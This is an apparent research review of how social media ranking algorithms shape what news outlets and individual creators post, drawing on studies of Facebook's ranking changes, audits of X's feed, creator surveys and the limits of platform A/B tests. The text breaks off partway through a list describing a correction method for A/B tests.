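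Traffic figures conflict on whether publishers lost readers because of the January 2018 change. In the first half of 2018, the conservative site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic compared with the previous six months, and ABC News lost 12%. LittleThings, a publisher of feel-good stories, closed after losing three quarters of its unpaid traffic from Facebook. But Gruen and Townes studied eight nonprofit newsrooms and found smaller and more varied declines in Facebook traffic than large commercial publishers had reported. The online magazine Slate had been losing Facebook traffic since January 2017, a year before the change. *Facebook News Feed changes in Germany* (2018), a report by EzyInsights, which sells social media data, reported an average fall in engagement of only 8% on German news pages over six months. Tabloid and viral pages lost the most engagement, while some traditional newspapers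 and broadcasters gained.

Chiou and Tucker (2025) make a more careful comparison in *Algorithms and Online News*. They compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits from Twitter between August 2017 and March 2018, to allow for seasonal changes in interest in news. After the January 2018 change, visits from Facebook fell by an estimated 4% relative to visits from Twitter. The margin of error runs from a fall of 19% to a rise of 14%, so the study rules out a collapse across the sector but not a substantial loss.

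They did find an effect from a less famous change in December 2017, when Facebook demoted "engagement bait", meaning posts that openly ask people to like, vote or share. Visits from Facebook then fell by about 14% relative to visits from Twitter, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The losses were concentrated among the newest quarter of sites.

Sites that were good at attracting visitors from search engines seemed to recover by January, while the others did not. Chiou and Tucker suggest that the sites that recovered may have replaced engagement bait with some other technique, or found a way to game the new ranking. If so, exogenous feedback occurred within a month. But the researchers did not look at what the sites posted, so the recovery may have had another cause.

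### German newspapers in 2013 and 2014

A better way to study content is to compare a newspaper's Facebook posts with its print edition. Both cover the same events and come from the same newsroom, but Facebook's software ranks only the posts.

Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, compared what German newspapers posted on Facebook with their print editions. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its ranking to show users more quality content from news publishers and fewer uninformative posts. After the changes, the newspapers posted about 30% more news about substantive political issues, relative to their print editions. The increase was balanced between parties, except that coverage of the Left Party, which the newspapers had under-represented on Facebook, grew more.

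The change in content was therefore benign, and it is much better evidence for the third link than the parties' complaints are. If an election had made politics more interesting, the print editions should have carried more politics too. An increase in Facebook use among people interested in politics would be harder to rule out, because it would affect the posts without affecting print.

A newspaper can also post more political news on Facebook without writing more of it, by choosing different articles from those it has already published. This still counts as exogenous feedback, because it changes the set of posts that Facebook ranks, but it is a much smaller change than sending more reporters to parliament.

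### Online headlines and the 2022 announcement

In the working paper *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) applies the same idea to the wording of individual headlines in American newspapers. Shen matches print and online versions of the same articles from eleven newspapers between 2017 and 2024, and links them to the newspapers' Facebook posts. The main test centres on 19 July 2022, when Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to reduce political content in users' feeds.

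Shen scores each headline for political slant and sentiment. The slant score depends on how much more often Democrats or Republicans in Congress use the headline's phrases, with negative scores for language more typical of Democrats and positive scores for language more typical of Republicans. A language model trained on tweets rates sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

Overall, online headlines were more negative than print ones and leaned further towards Democratic language, except at the Wall Street Journal, where they leaned further towards Republican language. But in a table of about 406,000 matched pairs, roughly 90% had the same slant score in both versions.

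To measure what happened after the announcement, Shen uses the equation

|s − p| = outlet effect + date effect + b₀|p| + b₁(after × |p|) + error,

where s is the slant of the Facebook post, p is the slant of the print headline, and "after" is 1 for posts published after the announcement and 0 for earlier ones. The outlet and date effects allow for lasting differences between newspapers and for news that affects all of them on the same day. The size of the print slant, |p|, serves as a measure of how political the story is. A negative b₁ means that the posts for more political stories moved closer to their print headlines after the announcement.

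| Measure | Weeks before and after | Posts | b₀ | b₁ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | 2 | 2,055 | 0.688 | −0.284 (0.094) |
| Slant | 3 | 3,202 | 0.714 | −0.304 (0.088) |
| Slant | 4 | 4,224 | 0.669 | −0.206 (0.092) |
| Sentiment | 3 | 3,202 | 0.170 | 0.020 (0.029) |

In the three-week comparison, each extra point of print slant was associated with a gap 0.71 larger before the announcement and 0.41 larger after it. Sentiment did not change detectably.

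This design helps to separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from that of readers' demand. If newspapers word their posts differently from their print headlines only because Facebook users and print subscribers have different tastes, the gap in wording should stay the same until those tastes change. Shen finds no sign that tastes changed over those weeks. Average views per post fell from about 100,000 to 73,000, but the share of viewers who commented on or shared a post stayed at roughly 0.34%. Shen also repeated the analysis for dates on which Facebook had announced nothing and found no significant effect on any of them.

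The newspapers' sentiment did not change, so the result does not support the 2018 complaints that the ranking had made coverage angrier, at least for these newspapers. If they had adopted a negative tone to win comments and shares, they should have had less reason to use it once these counted for less on political posts. Shen thinks it reasonable that only slant changed, because the announcement concerned politics.

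### Did the headlines become more moderate?

Shen concludes that the newspapers moderated their political framing when Facebook reduced the reward for it. Another of the paper's regressions, which relates the slant of the post directly to the slant of the print headline, makes this doubtful. Before the announcement, each point of slant in the headline was associated with 0.34 points of slant in the same direction in the post, compared with 0.63 points afterwards.

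Before the announcement, the Facebook post for a story with a print headline slant of 2 would on average have had a slant about 0.7 higher than the post for a story with a neutral print headline. After the announcement, the difference would have been about 1.3. Posts for such stories moved closer to print by becoming more slanted.

This fits better with another explanation in the paper, that editors put less work into rewriting headlines for Facebook once political posts brought them fewer views. Editors would still be responding to the ranking, because the change made rewriting less worthwhile. But that would not mean that the earlier ranking had made the newspapers more partisan, or that they became less partisan when Facebook changed it.

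The slant score can also rate one headline as more partisan than another when few readers would agree. In one of Shen's examples, a New York Times article about a Republican health plan, the online headline describes a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" and has a slant of −7.17, while the print headline describes a plan for "Dismantling the Care Act" and has a slant of 0. The difference presumably comes from the law's full name, which Democrats use more often and which an editor might shorten to save space in print.

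News events could produce the same result. If Congress took up a bill with a partisan-sounding name soon after the announcement, editors would use that name in both versions, and the gap between them would shrink. The date effects would not fully remove this, because they account only for changes that affect all stories equally, and this one would affect mainly political stories. The tests on other dates make such a coincidence less likely but cannot rule it out, because Facebook made only one announcement in July 2022.

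Facebook had already said in February 2021 that it would test ways of showing less political content, and had extended those tests since, so editors who followed this news could have changed their habits before the announcement. The standard errors may also be too small, because they group posts by newspaper and the sample includes at most eleven newspapers.

Comparing the same newspapers' posts on Twitter would help show what caused the convergence. A change in the news or in newsroom staffing should produce convergence there too, whereas a response to Facebook's ranking might not.

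This is still one of the stronger cases when judged by the four links. Political posts got fewer views and so lost some of their reward, Facebook had announced the change publicly, and the posts changed within weeks. Shen doesn't test the last link, although the rewritten posts went back into Facebook's feed.

### How much of the slant comes from the algorithm?

Shen also builds a model to estimate how much online slant the ranking causes. In the model, users like posts that match their politics and posts that are out of character for the outlet, such as a conservative headline in the New York Times. The ranking puts its own weights on both qualities and on expected engagement. Outlets then choose whether to add slant to their print headlines.

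The estimates suggest that outlets care about views but not about comments or shares for their own sake. Shen calculates that removing the ranking's own weights on slant would eliminate about 90% of the slant that could be removed, while removing its weight on expected engagement would eliminate only 16%. In this model, most of the effect therefore comes from the extra weight the ranking gives to slanted posts, which Shen infers from the number of views, and little comes from the engagement metric itself.

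That inference requires views to depend only on the algorithm. But when a reader shares a post, her friends are more likely to see it, so views also depend on what readers like. Some of the effect that the model attributes to the ranking may therefore come from reader demand.

Shen's estimate that the ranking roughly tripled the reward for slant also seems too high. The paper reaches it by adding a weight of about 2 on expected engagement to direct weights about as large as users' own preferences. But in the model's formula, the effect of the engagement weight must be multiplied by the probability that a viewer engages. That probability is 0.34%, so a weight of 2.2 adds less than 1% of users' own preference for slant, instead of doubling it. The 90% figure is less affected by this mistake, but it still depends on treating views as the algorithm's choice.

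### How newsrooms use click data

Editors would need to notice what the ranking favours, and many newsrooms employ people to do this. Shen notes that the New York Times appointed its first social media editor in 2009 and the Wall Street Journal set up a dedicated search team in 2019. Job descriptions for these roles typically include rewriting headlines for search engines, spotting trends and monitoring how articles rank.

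Newsrooms differ in who sees traffic figures and how they use them. For *Metrics at Work* (2020), the sociologist Angèle Christin observed a news site in New York and another in Paris. In New York, editors used the figures to make decisions, while writers mostly tried to ignore them. Journalists in Paris criticised the figures more but also worried about them more. Caitlin Petre reports in *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021) that Gawker Media displayed its traffic figures on screens in the office, while most New York Times reporters could not see such figures at the time of her research. The same change in a ranking might therefore affect one newsroom's output within days and barely affect another's.

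An editor cannot tell from click data whether an article did well because readers wanted it or because Facebook showed it to more of them. A site can separate the two with a headline test, in which it shows visitors different headlines for the same article at random and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed about 105,000 headline variants from such tests by the website Upworthy. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%.

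Ranking cannot explain that difference, because each visitor saw a randomly chosen headline. If a newsroom always keeps the winning headline, its headlines will gradually become more negative, even if it has never posted on Facebook.

### Did the press not always do this?

One view is that Facebook's ranking only passes on what people want, and that editors would supply it anyway. Newspapers competed for readers long before software ranked their articles, and Shen cites earlier research by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, which found that American newspapers adjusted their slant to what their readers wanted. There is similar demand on Facebook, where Garz and Sörensen compared posts on the same topic from the same outlet and found that users engaged more, and especially left more likes, when a post suited their politics.

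Readers' demand does matter, as the objection says, because without it neither provocation nor slant would win any engagement. But a ranking can change which parts of that demand it rewards. A newspaper sells a copy whether the buyer reads it quietly or argues about it with his neighbours. Facebook's system gave an article no points when someone read it and moved on, 1 point for a like and 30 for a significant comment. An editor could respond by choosing more divisive subjects, even if her readers' tastes had not changed.

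Demand alone also doesn't easily explain why content changes when the ranking does. German newspapers posted more political news relative to their print editions after Facebook began to favour it, and American newspapers reworded their political posts within weeks of the 2022 announcement. Both findings have weaknesses, but neither would be expected if editors responded only to slow changes in taste. The complaints of 2018 are weaker evidence on this point, because nobody has compared the parties' Facebook posts with, say, their leaflets from the same months.

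### The fall and return of political news

Between 2021 and 2024 Facebook did roughly the opposite of what the parties had complained about, giving less weight to comments and shares on political posts and showing users less political content and news. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations as a proxy for how many people saw the posts.

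| Period | Average reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| April to December 2024 | 633 |
| From December 2024 | 1,193 |

The fall from the first period to the lowest point is 78%. Over the same years, reactions rose on 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League. Traffic to the news organisations' own websites did not decline similarly. This makes it unlikely that people had simply left Facebook or lost interest in news, and is strong evidence that the ranking reduced the reward for news.

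Talaga and colleagues found that news organisations kept posting at a stable rate, and that the weekly number of posts did not correlate significantly with reactions. Posting a link to an existing article takes very little effort, so a newsroom may have no reason to stop even when few people see the posts.

Media pages may have shifted somewhat from news to other kinds of post. Shen's figures for their Facebook posts run from April 2017 to the end of 2024, divided at May 2022. They work out at about 16,300 news posts a month in the earlier period and 15,200 in the later one, a fall of 7%. Other posts, including sport, entertainment and promotions, rose from about 9,300 to 11,300 a month. One would expect this if outlets were moving away from what the ranking demoted. But the earlier period also includes most of the Covid pandemic and nearly all of Donald Trump's first presidency, when there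 may have been more news to post.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop demoting political content. Average reactions to news posts nearly doubled, but only outlets of low and medium quality gained. Talaga and colleagues caution that Trump's return to office may have contributed. Their data end on 13 February 2025, too early to show whether publishers changed what they posted.

The reversal offers a test of Shen's result. If newspapers stopped rewriting political headlines because the posts brought so few views, they should have started again in 2025, making their posts differ more from the print headlines. Shen's data end in December 2024, so the test would need later data.

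## How do individual creators respond to what the ranking rewards?

Unlike newspapers, most individual creators have no staff to read their traffic figures, so they have to guess what the ranking favours from likes, replies and view counts. Their responses are also harder to study, because researchers can compare a newspaper's Facebook posts with its print edition, but most creators have no print edition. Several audits have measured what the feed promotes on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023). It is harder to show that people then changed what they wrote, and harder still to show that the ranking caused the change.

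### What Twitter's ranking promoted in February 2023

Researchers can find out what a ranking rewards by comparing the posts it picks for a user with those the user would see in chronological order. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this for 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. Participants saw the top ten tweets from each of their two feeds, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see more like it. Immorlica and colleagues took their data on anger and favourites from this audit but counted 1,730 participants, perhaps because people could take part once in each of four rounds.

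The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. The people who wrote the ranked tweets seemed 0.47 standard deviations angrier, and the tweets were 0.24 more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The researchers put the same questions about the tweets to the language model GPT-4 and got similar results.

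Each participant rated tweets from both of their own feeds, so differences between people cannot explain these results. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18), which is evidence against the explanation that people like angry tweets. Someone who writes angry political tweets could therefore gain reach among readers who would rather have seen something else.

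Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each reader's feed by what that reader said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly changed, so a commentator who insults the other party would still do well with her own supporters under this ranking.

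The audit covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. It also cannot measure how authors respond to the ranking. If the ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed would have become angrier too, and the difference between the feeds might have stayed the same. Milli and colleagues warn that the long-term effect on content may therefore be larger than the one they measured.

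### Later audits of X

For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 4,965 American users from July to September 2023. Some participants, 784 at the start and 599 at the end, used a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
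|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

News outlets lost more than half their share of the feed, while activists and entertainers gained. The algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, so some of the fall in news outlets' share may come from these additions rather than from a lower score for news. The cause matters little to a reporter who wants readers, but it matters for establishing which features of a post the ranking rewards.

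People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed also followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, turning it off did not reduce the number of such accounts they followed. An activist whose post does well may therefore keep some of the new followers even if X later changes its ranking, so the reward may be larger than one day's view count indicates.

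For a later audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) set up 1,120 accounts operated by a language model, which chose the posts to like and the people to follow. Each account had one of 14 invented personalities, based on census data and a survey of political attitudes. The accounts received more than 200,000 posts from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the American presidential election.

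Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (margin of error 14% to 70%). They made up 3.9% of the chronological feed, which implies about 5.4% of the algorithmic one. Polarising posts were 32% more common in the algorithmic feed and right-leaning posts 23% more common, while the share of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly.

The accounts with left-leaning personalities saw 80% more toxic posts in the algorithmic feed, while those with right-leaning personalities saw no significant increase. The reward for toxicity therefore seems to depend on the audience. But this does not show that left-wing authors gained from being toxic, because some of the toxic posts may have come from their opponents. The audit also used new accounts run by a language model, and people with years of history on X may see something different.

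*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) reports an audit of Twitter's feed around the 2022 American midterm elections. The algorithm influenced how much election content, partisan content and low-quality information people saw, but these effects were small compared with the differences between people who followed left-leaning and right-leaning networks. For people who wrote political tweets, who followed them may have mattered more than how the algorithm ranked them.

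X has changed its ranking since all these audits. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that the code published in March 2023 gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. X published its code again in January 2026, and the reply weight was down to 5 in the figures it published that August.

A lower weight on replies should reduce the reward for starting arguments, provided the other weights do not fall too, but it may also hurt careful authors. Li and Gao compared tweets from the 2024 election that had the same total engagement. Replies made up 46% of the engagement with tweets that linked to credible sources and 33% with tweets that linked to unreliable ones. A lower reply weight would therefore reduce the ranking scores of the credible tweets more, unless their authors found another way to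 attract attention.

### How creators learn what works

Creators cannot run an audit before every post, so they rely on their own figures and on what other creators tell them. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) reviews earlier research on the conclusions they draw. Some think recommenders favour provocative or controversial material and adjust their work to suit, for instance by making clickbait or conspiracy videos. Others ask viewers to comment, or add popular hashtags such as #fyp, short for TikTok's "For You" page. Some leave abusive comments in place because they believe these increase their reach.

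View counts are a poor guide to whether any of this works. Suppose 1,000 creators each try a trick that has no effect. Views vary by chance, so about 500 of them will get more views than on their previous video. The others have little reason to mention the trick again, so a newcomer who asks for advice will hear mostly from people for whom it seemed to work.

People who can see engagement metrics don't always try to raise them. On the social network Bluesky, users can build feeds that select posts for others to read. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) reports that feed builders can see measures such as likes and daily users but mostly don't optimise for them. One of them said, "These metrics don't really affect what I do." However, feed builders don't write the posts, and they may care less about reach than someone who earns a living from a video channel.

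### Why a false belief can still change content

Suppose the cook hears that the video app ranks videos higher if they begin with a question. The ranking ignores questions, but the app's catalogue changes anyway, because she and thousands of other creators believe the rumour and start opening with questions such as "Have you ever ruined a risotto?"

In this case, creators have not detected a real reward, so the first two of the four links are missing. The content has still changed, and the new videos go back into the app's pool. An investigator who checked only the features that the ranking really favours would miss the change. To undo it, the app's engineers would have to persuade creators that the rumour was false, because no weight caused the change and adjusting one would not reverse it.

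Retraining can make the rumour true. If the most ambitious creators are the first to open with a question, and their videos are better in other ways, videos that open with a question will have longer watch times. A model trained on those data may then learn to score such videos highly.

Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, found that social media users overestimate how outraged other people are when they post. Those who spent more time on social media to learn about politics overestimated it more. In experiments, this error also led people to believe that hostile communication was more normal than it was. Someone with that impression might write more angrily to fit in, even if the ranking gave anger no advantage.

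### Would creators argue with hateful commenters for reach?

Shim and Jhaver tested how much beliefs about the algorithm influence creators' responses to belittling comments. They surveyed 584 self-described content creators who had posted within the past month. Participants imagined a post with about 100 comments, ten of which subtly belittled their gender, race, religion or another part of their identity. They then rated the expected benefit of three responses on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning a greater benefit. The table shows the average ratings.

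| Expected benefit | Deleting | Replying | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional safety | 5.03 | 3.66 | 4.65 |
| Public image | 4.50 | 4.40 | 4.20 |
| Reach through the algorithm | 4.05 | 4.58 | 4.23 |

Creators expected replying to such comments to bring the most reach and deleting them to bring the least. They also tended to think that receiving these comments helps a post, with an average answer of 4.58 on a scale where 4 meant no effect.

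Creators' beliefs about reach did not predict how they would respond to abuse. Each additional point of expected emotional safety was associated with 0.29 points more willingness to reply, and each point of expected benefit to their image with 0.37 points more. For expected reach, the figure was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero with this sample. The association between expected reach and willingness to delete or ignore abuse was practically zero. Creators were willing to remove abuse when they thought it would make them feel safer, whether or not they expected to lose viewers.

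This is one of the few direct tests of whether a belief about the ranking leads to action, and it found no evidence that it does. But the case was unusually painful. The cook might refuse to argue with bigots even if it would bring her a few more views, and still open her next video with something shocking. Participants were also responding to an imaginary post, and some may not have wanted to admit, even to themselves, that they would accept abuse in exchange for reach. Comparing their beliefs with the comments they had actually deleted would give better evidence.

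### Do likes teach people to express outrage?

The best-known study of whether feedback changes what people post is *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021). It covers 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, the tweets concerned heated subjects such as Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, then examined how each user's later tweets related to the response to earlier ones. Users who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again.

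This pattern could have another cause. During a confirmation hearing, for example, outraged tweets may get more likes because more people are following the news, and the same people may tweet more outrage the next day because the hearing has got worse. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in simulated versions of Twitter, with 240 participants in total, and found the same effect. This makes it more likely that the feedback itself changes what people write.

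Creators would get some of this feedback without ranking, however, because people would like each other's angry tweets in a chronological feed too. Suppose a user posts a calm tweet and an angry one, and each reaches 100 people. Two like the calm tweet and three like the angry one, so the extra like comes from the readers' taste. If the ranking shows the angry tweet to 200 people instead, it will get six likes at the same rate, and the additional three come from the ranking. The user sees only the totals of six and two, so she can't tell how much of the difference is due to the ranking.

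Two studies together make it plausible that Twitter's ranking increased outrage. In an audit, Milli and colleagues found that the ranking favoured angry tweets, and Brady and colleagues found that people who get more likes for outrage express more of it. But the two studies examined different people in different years. Neither followed the same authors before and after a change in the ranking, so neither shows how much outrage the ranking added. The tweets that Brady and colleagues studied also predate Twitter's change of ownership in 2022, and both studies predate the new weights of 2026.

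Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, were less sensitive to likes and retweets. Under a ranking that favours anger, moderate users may therefore learn to express more of it (adaptation). Users who are already angry may write as before but reach more people, which can change the mix of content if calmer users around them give up (selection).

Feedback might also teach people to write better posts, and measuring only outrage would not show this. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), a study of Reddit, uses broader measures. It matches posts that received positive feedback with similar posts that did not, and tracks how closely each author's later posts resemble the original in wording, how often the author posts, what scores the posts receive and how often moderators remove them. The same measures on X would help to show whether authors who gain reach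 become more useful, become more popular or just post more often. An improvement is quite possible, since the German newspapers that Facebook favoured for quality content in 2013 and 2014 responded by posting more political news.

### Separating ranking, payment and taste

A platform can change what creators make by changing what it pays for, even if it leaves the ranking alone. Suppose a video site shares its advertising income with creators and allows a second advertisement only in videos of at least eight minutes. A cook with a seven-minute risotto video adds a minute about her grandmother to qualify. If the site also ranks videos by watch time, she had a second reason to make the video longer, so its length alone doesn't show how much the ranking influenced her.

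The distribution of video lengths can help tell these causes apart. A payment threshold at eight minutes should produce a cluster of videos just over that length and a shortage just below it. Ranking by watch time gives creators a reason to lengthen videos of any duration, so it should not produce a jump at eight minutes, and neither should a growing taste for long videos. If the cluster moves when the site lowers its threshold to six minutes, payment is almost certainly responsible.

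In music, too, a shorter introduction can have several explanations. If a streaming service pays for a song once someone has listened for 30 seconds, a songwriter has a reason to bring the chorus forward. She has a similar reason if the service's recommender demotes songs that people skip, or if listeners have become less patient because skipping is easy. But the payment rule gives her no reason to care whether people keep listening after 30 seconds, whereas a recommender that counts skips does. Payment per play also favours short songs, since two two-minute songs can earn twice as much as one four-minute song in the same listening time.

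The effect of ranking is hardest to separate out when the platform also pays for engagement, because the payments reward the same reactions as the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calm post gets 1,000 views and the ranking raises a provocative one to 2,000. At a dollar per thousand views, provocation earns the author an extra dollar. Without the payment she would gain only attention, and without the ranking there would be no extra views to pay for. The two effects multiply, so neither can be assigned its own percentage of the provocation.

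Researchers can still measure what payment adds. On a platform such as X or TikTok, they could compare creators whose audiences are just large enough to join a payment scheme with creators whose audiences are just too small. Both groups face the same ranking, but only one gets paid. If the posts of those who qualify become more provocative afterwards, payment is the likely reason. To measure the effect of the ranking, researchers would need its weights to change while the payment rules stayed the same.

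### Unequal earnings and who stays

Selection depends on how a platform divides attention among creators. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded in 2023, the median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one. A beginner's post would be unusual in the algorithmic feed. But part of the difference arises because the chronological feed shows the newest posts first, before they have had time to collect likes. In the November 2024 audit, Morosini and colleagues found no significant overall advantage for high-reach posts, although the share of such posts rose by 38% for right-leaning accounts and fell by 11% for left-leaning ones.

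Creators' incomes are more unequal than most people's wages. In *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026) studied monthly earnings on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly for additional work. Patreon does little to help fans discover creators, so most creators bring their audience from elsewhere. They selected creators who listed only one social media platform, or none, and compared their earnings in March of 2018, 2021 and 2024. Creators who listed only YouTube earned an average of $250 a month, but half of them earned $47 or less. Those who listed only Twitter earned an average of $373, and half earned $72 or less.

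For the highest earners, the researchers fitted a power law, in which the share of creators earning more than an amount x is proportional to

x^(−(α − 1)).

A smaller α (not the α used earlier) means that the top earners get a larger share of the money. Among creators who used only Instagram, α fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. This means that, of the creators earning above any given level in this upper range, about 14% earned more than ten times that level in 2024, up from about 8% in 2021. Earnings among creators from YouTube, Twitch and Facebook also became more concentrated.

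Strauss and colleagues think it plausible that recommenders are responsible, because showing people what is already popular gives successful creators more attention, but they explain why the data cannot prove it. A creator's Patreon income is the product of the attention she gets, the share of viewers who become paying fans, and what each fan pays. If big channels have become better at persuading viewers to subscribe, earnings will have become more unequal even if attention has not. Many creators, especially large ones, also hide their earnings, so the researchers estimated them from other data, such as subscriber numbers. Patreon income also excludes advertising and sponsorship, which may be even more unequal.

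Unequal earnings are not evidence that creators of a particular kind are leaving. Someone who earns $47 a month from Patreon probably did not start posting for the money and may keep posting without it. Income should mainly affect whether people in the middle continue, since they might just manage to live from their work.

The Patreon data contain one possible sign of creators leaving. Facebook was the only platform with fewer creators in the sample in 2024 than in 2021. Some Facebook creators may have given up, but others may have opened an Instagram account, which would have removed them from the sample because it includes only creators who use one platform. Earnings from three separate months are not enough to tell which happened.

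## Why do a platform's own experiments miss the effect?

Platforms usually test a new ranking with an A/B test. They randomly assign users to two groups, give one group the new ranking, and compare the groups' clicks, watch time or survey answers. Because assignment is random, nothing else should differ systematically between the groups. This is a good way to measure how users react to a given set of videos, but a poor way to measure how creators react, because both groups watch videos from the same catalogue.

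### A test on 1% of users

Suppose each of the cook's videos gets 100,000 views, and the app tests a new ranking on 1% of its users. The new ranking shows videos with shocking openings twice as often. If she films a shocking opening, she gets 2,000 views from those users instead of 1,000, and still gets 99,000 from everyone else. Her views rise by 1%, which she would never notice among the usual ups and downs. If the app launched the ranking to everyone, the same opening could double her views.

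A test on half the users would give her a much stronger incentive, since the opening would bring 50% more views. But her new videos would go to both groups, so comparing the groups would still not reveal the change. The table continues the example, assuming that the old ranking shows shocking videos in proportion to their share of the catalogue and that creators respond after the launch until half of all videos are shocking.

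| Stage | Shocking share of catalogue | Shocking share of feed, old ranking | Shocking share of feed, new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| After creators respond | 50% | 50% | 67% |

The test measures an increase of 13 percentage points, but the launch eventually raises the share from 20% to 67%, an increase of 47 points. Keeping a few users on the old ranking after the launch would not reveal the error, because their feeds would be 50% shocking by then and the comparison would show a difference of only 17 points.

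Hron and colleagues argue that A/B tests are bad at measuring effects on creators because creators are hard to assign to separate groups and often take time to adapt their content. An experiment on the short-video platform Kwai illustrates the delay. In *Creator-Side Recommender System*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested software that looks for the users most likely to like or comment on each new video. The number of creators posting each day rose only gradually, and was 2.9% higher after 21 days. The team's ordinary tests lasted seven days, so they used a faster measure, the number of new videos that reached a given number of views. Neither measure shows whether creators changed what they filmed.

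The two groups can also affect each other through the training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes how this happens when a new algorithm promotes recent videos. Users in the treatment group watch more of them, and the platform adds their behaviour to the data that train both algorithms, so the old algorithm learns from the new one's results. Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" and find evidence of it in a large test on a global recommender. One remedy is to train each algorithm only on its own group's data, but each then has less to learn from, and the two groups still share a catalogue.

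### Tests that assign creators instead of users

A platform can instead assign creators at random and apply the new ranking only to the treatment group's videos. But creators compete for the same places in users' feeds, so the treatment given to one group alters the results of the other, a problem called interference.

If 100 equally good videos share 1,000 views, each gets 10. If the platform then applies the new ranking to 50 of them, making them twice as likely to be shown as the others, those 50 get 667 views in total and the others get 333. The new ranking therefore seems to double a creator's audience. But the treated videos gained only by taking views from the rest, so if the platform applied the ranking to all 100, each would get 10 views again.

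Comparing likes per view instead of total likes would remove this error, but another error can remain if the new ranking sends treated videos to different people. Suppose keen viewers like 10% of what they watch and other viewers like 2%. If keen viewers provide 60% of the treated videos' views and 40% of the others', the like rates will be 6.8% and 5.2%, even if the videos are equally good. A full launch could not send every video to more of the keen viewers, because their number is limited.

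### The Weixin Channels experiment

In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024), Zhan, Han and colleagues measured how misleading such tests can be. They worked with Weixin Channels, the short-video platform inside China's largest messaging app, on an algorithm for videos that creators pay to promote.

The researchers randomly divided viewers and creators into three markets of equal size. Viewers could see promoted videos only from creators in their own market. The first market ran an ordinary creator test, with half the creators on the new algorithm. In the second, all creators were on the new algorithm, and in the third, all were on the old one. Comparing the second and third markets measures the new algorithm's effect without interference, because videos on the new algorithm never compete with videos on the old one. The experiment ran for eight days in May and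 June 2024 and covered about a million videos.

In the first market, the treated videos got 56% of the views instead of 50%. Their viewers also differed from those of the untreated videos by 7% to 9% on four characteristics that predict engagement. The researchers tracked three kinds of engagement, which they keep confidential.

| Outcome | Usual comparison of creators | Comparison of separate markets |
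|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant gain | No significant effect |
| 2 | Significant gain | Significant loss |
| 3 | Gain | Gain |

On the second outcome, the usual comparison would have led the company to launch a worse algorithm. The separate markets are also an imperfect standard, because each contained only a third of the creators and viewers, and an algorithm may work differently in a larger market.

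Zhan and colleagues also developed a way to correct the ordinary creator test. It starts from the 15 or so videos that could realistically have filled a given place in a viewer's feed. The probability that the algorithm shows video k is

exp(sₖ + wₖdₖ) / (exp(s₁ + w₁d₁) + … + exp(s₁₅ + w₁₅d₁₅)),

where s is a video's score under the old algorithm, d is the amount that the new algorithm adds, and w is 1 for treated videos and 0 for the others. The calculation has four steps:

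1. A neural network estimates s and d from the videos that the algorithm actually showed.
2. Another model predicts how each viewer would respond to each candidate video.
3. The researchers calculate the expected response with every w set to 1, and subtract the expected response with every w set to 0.
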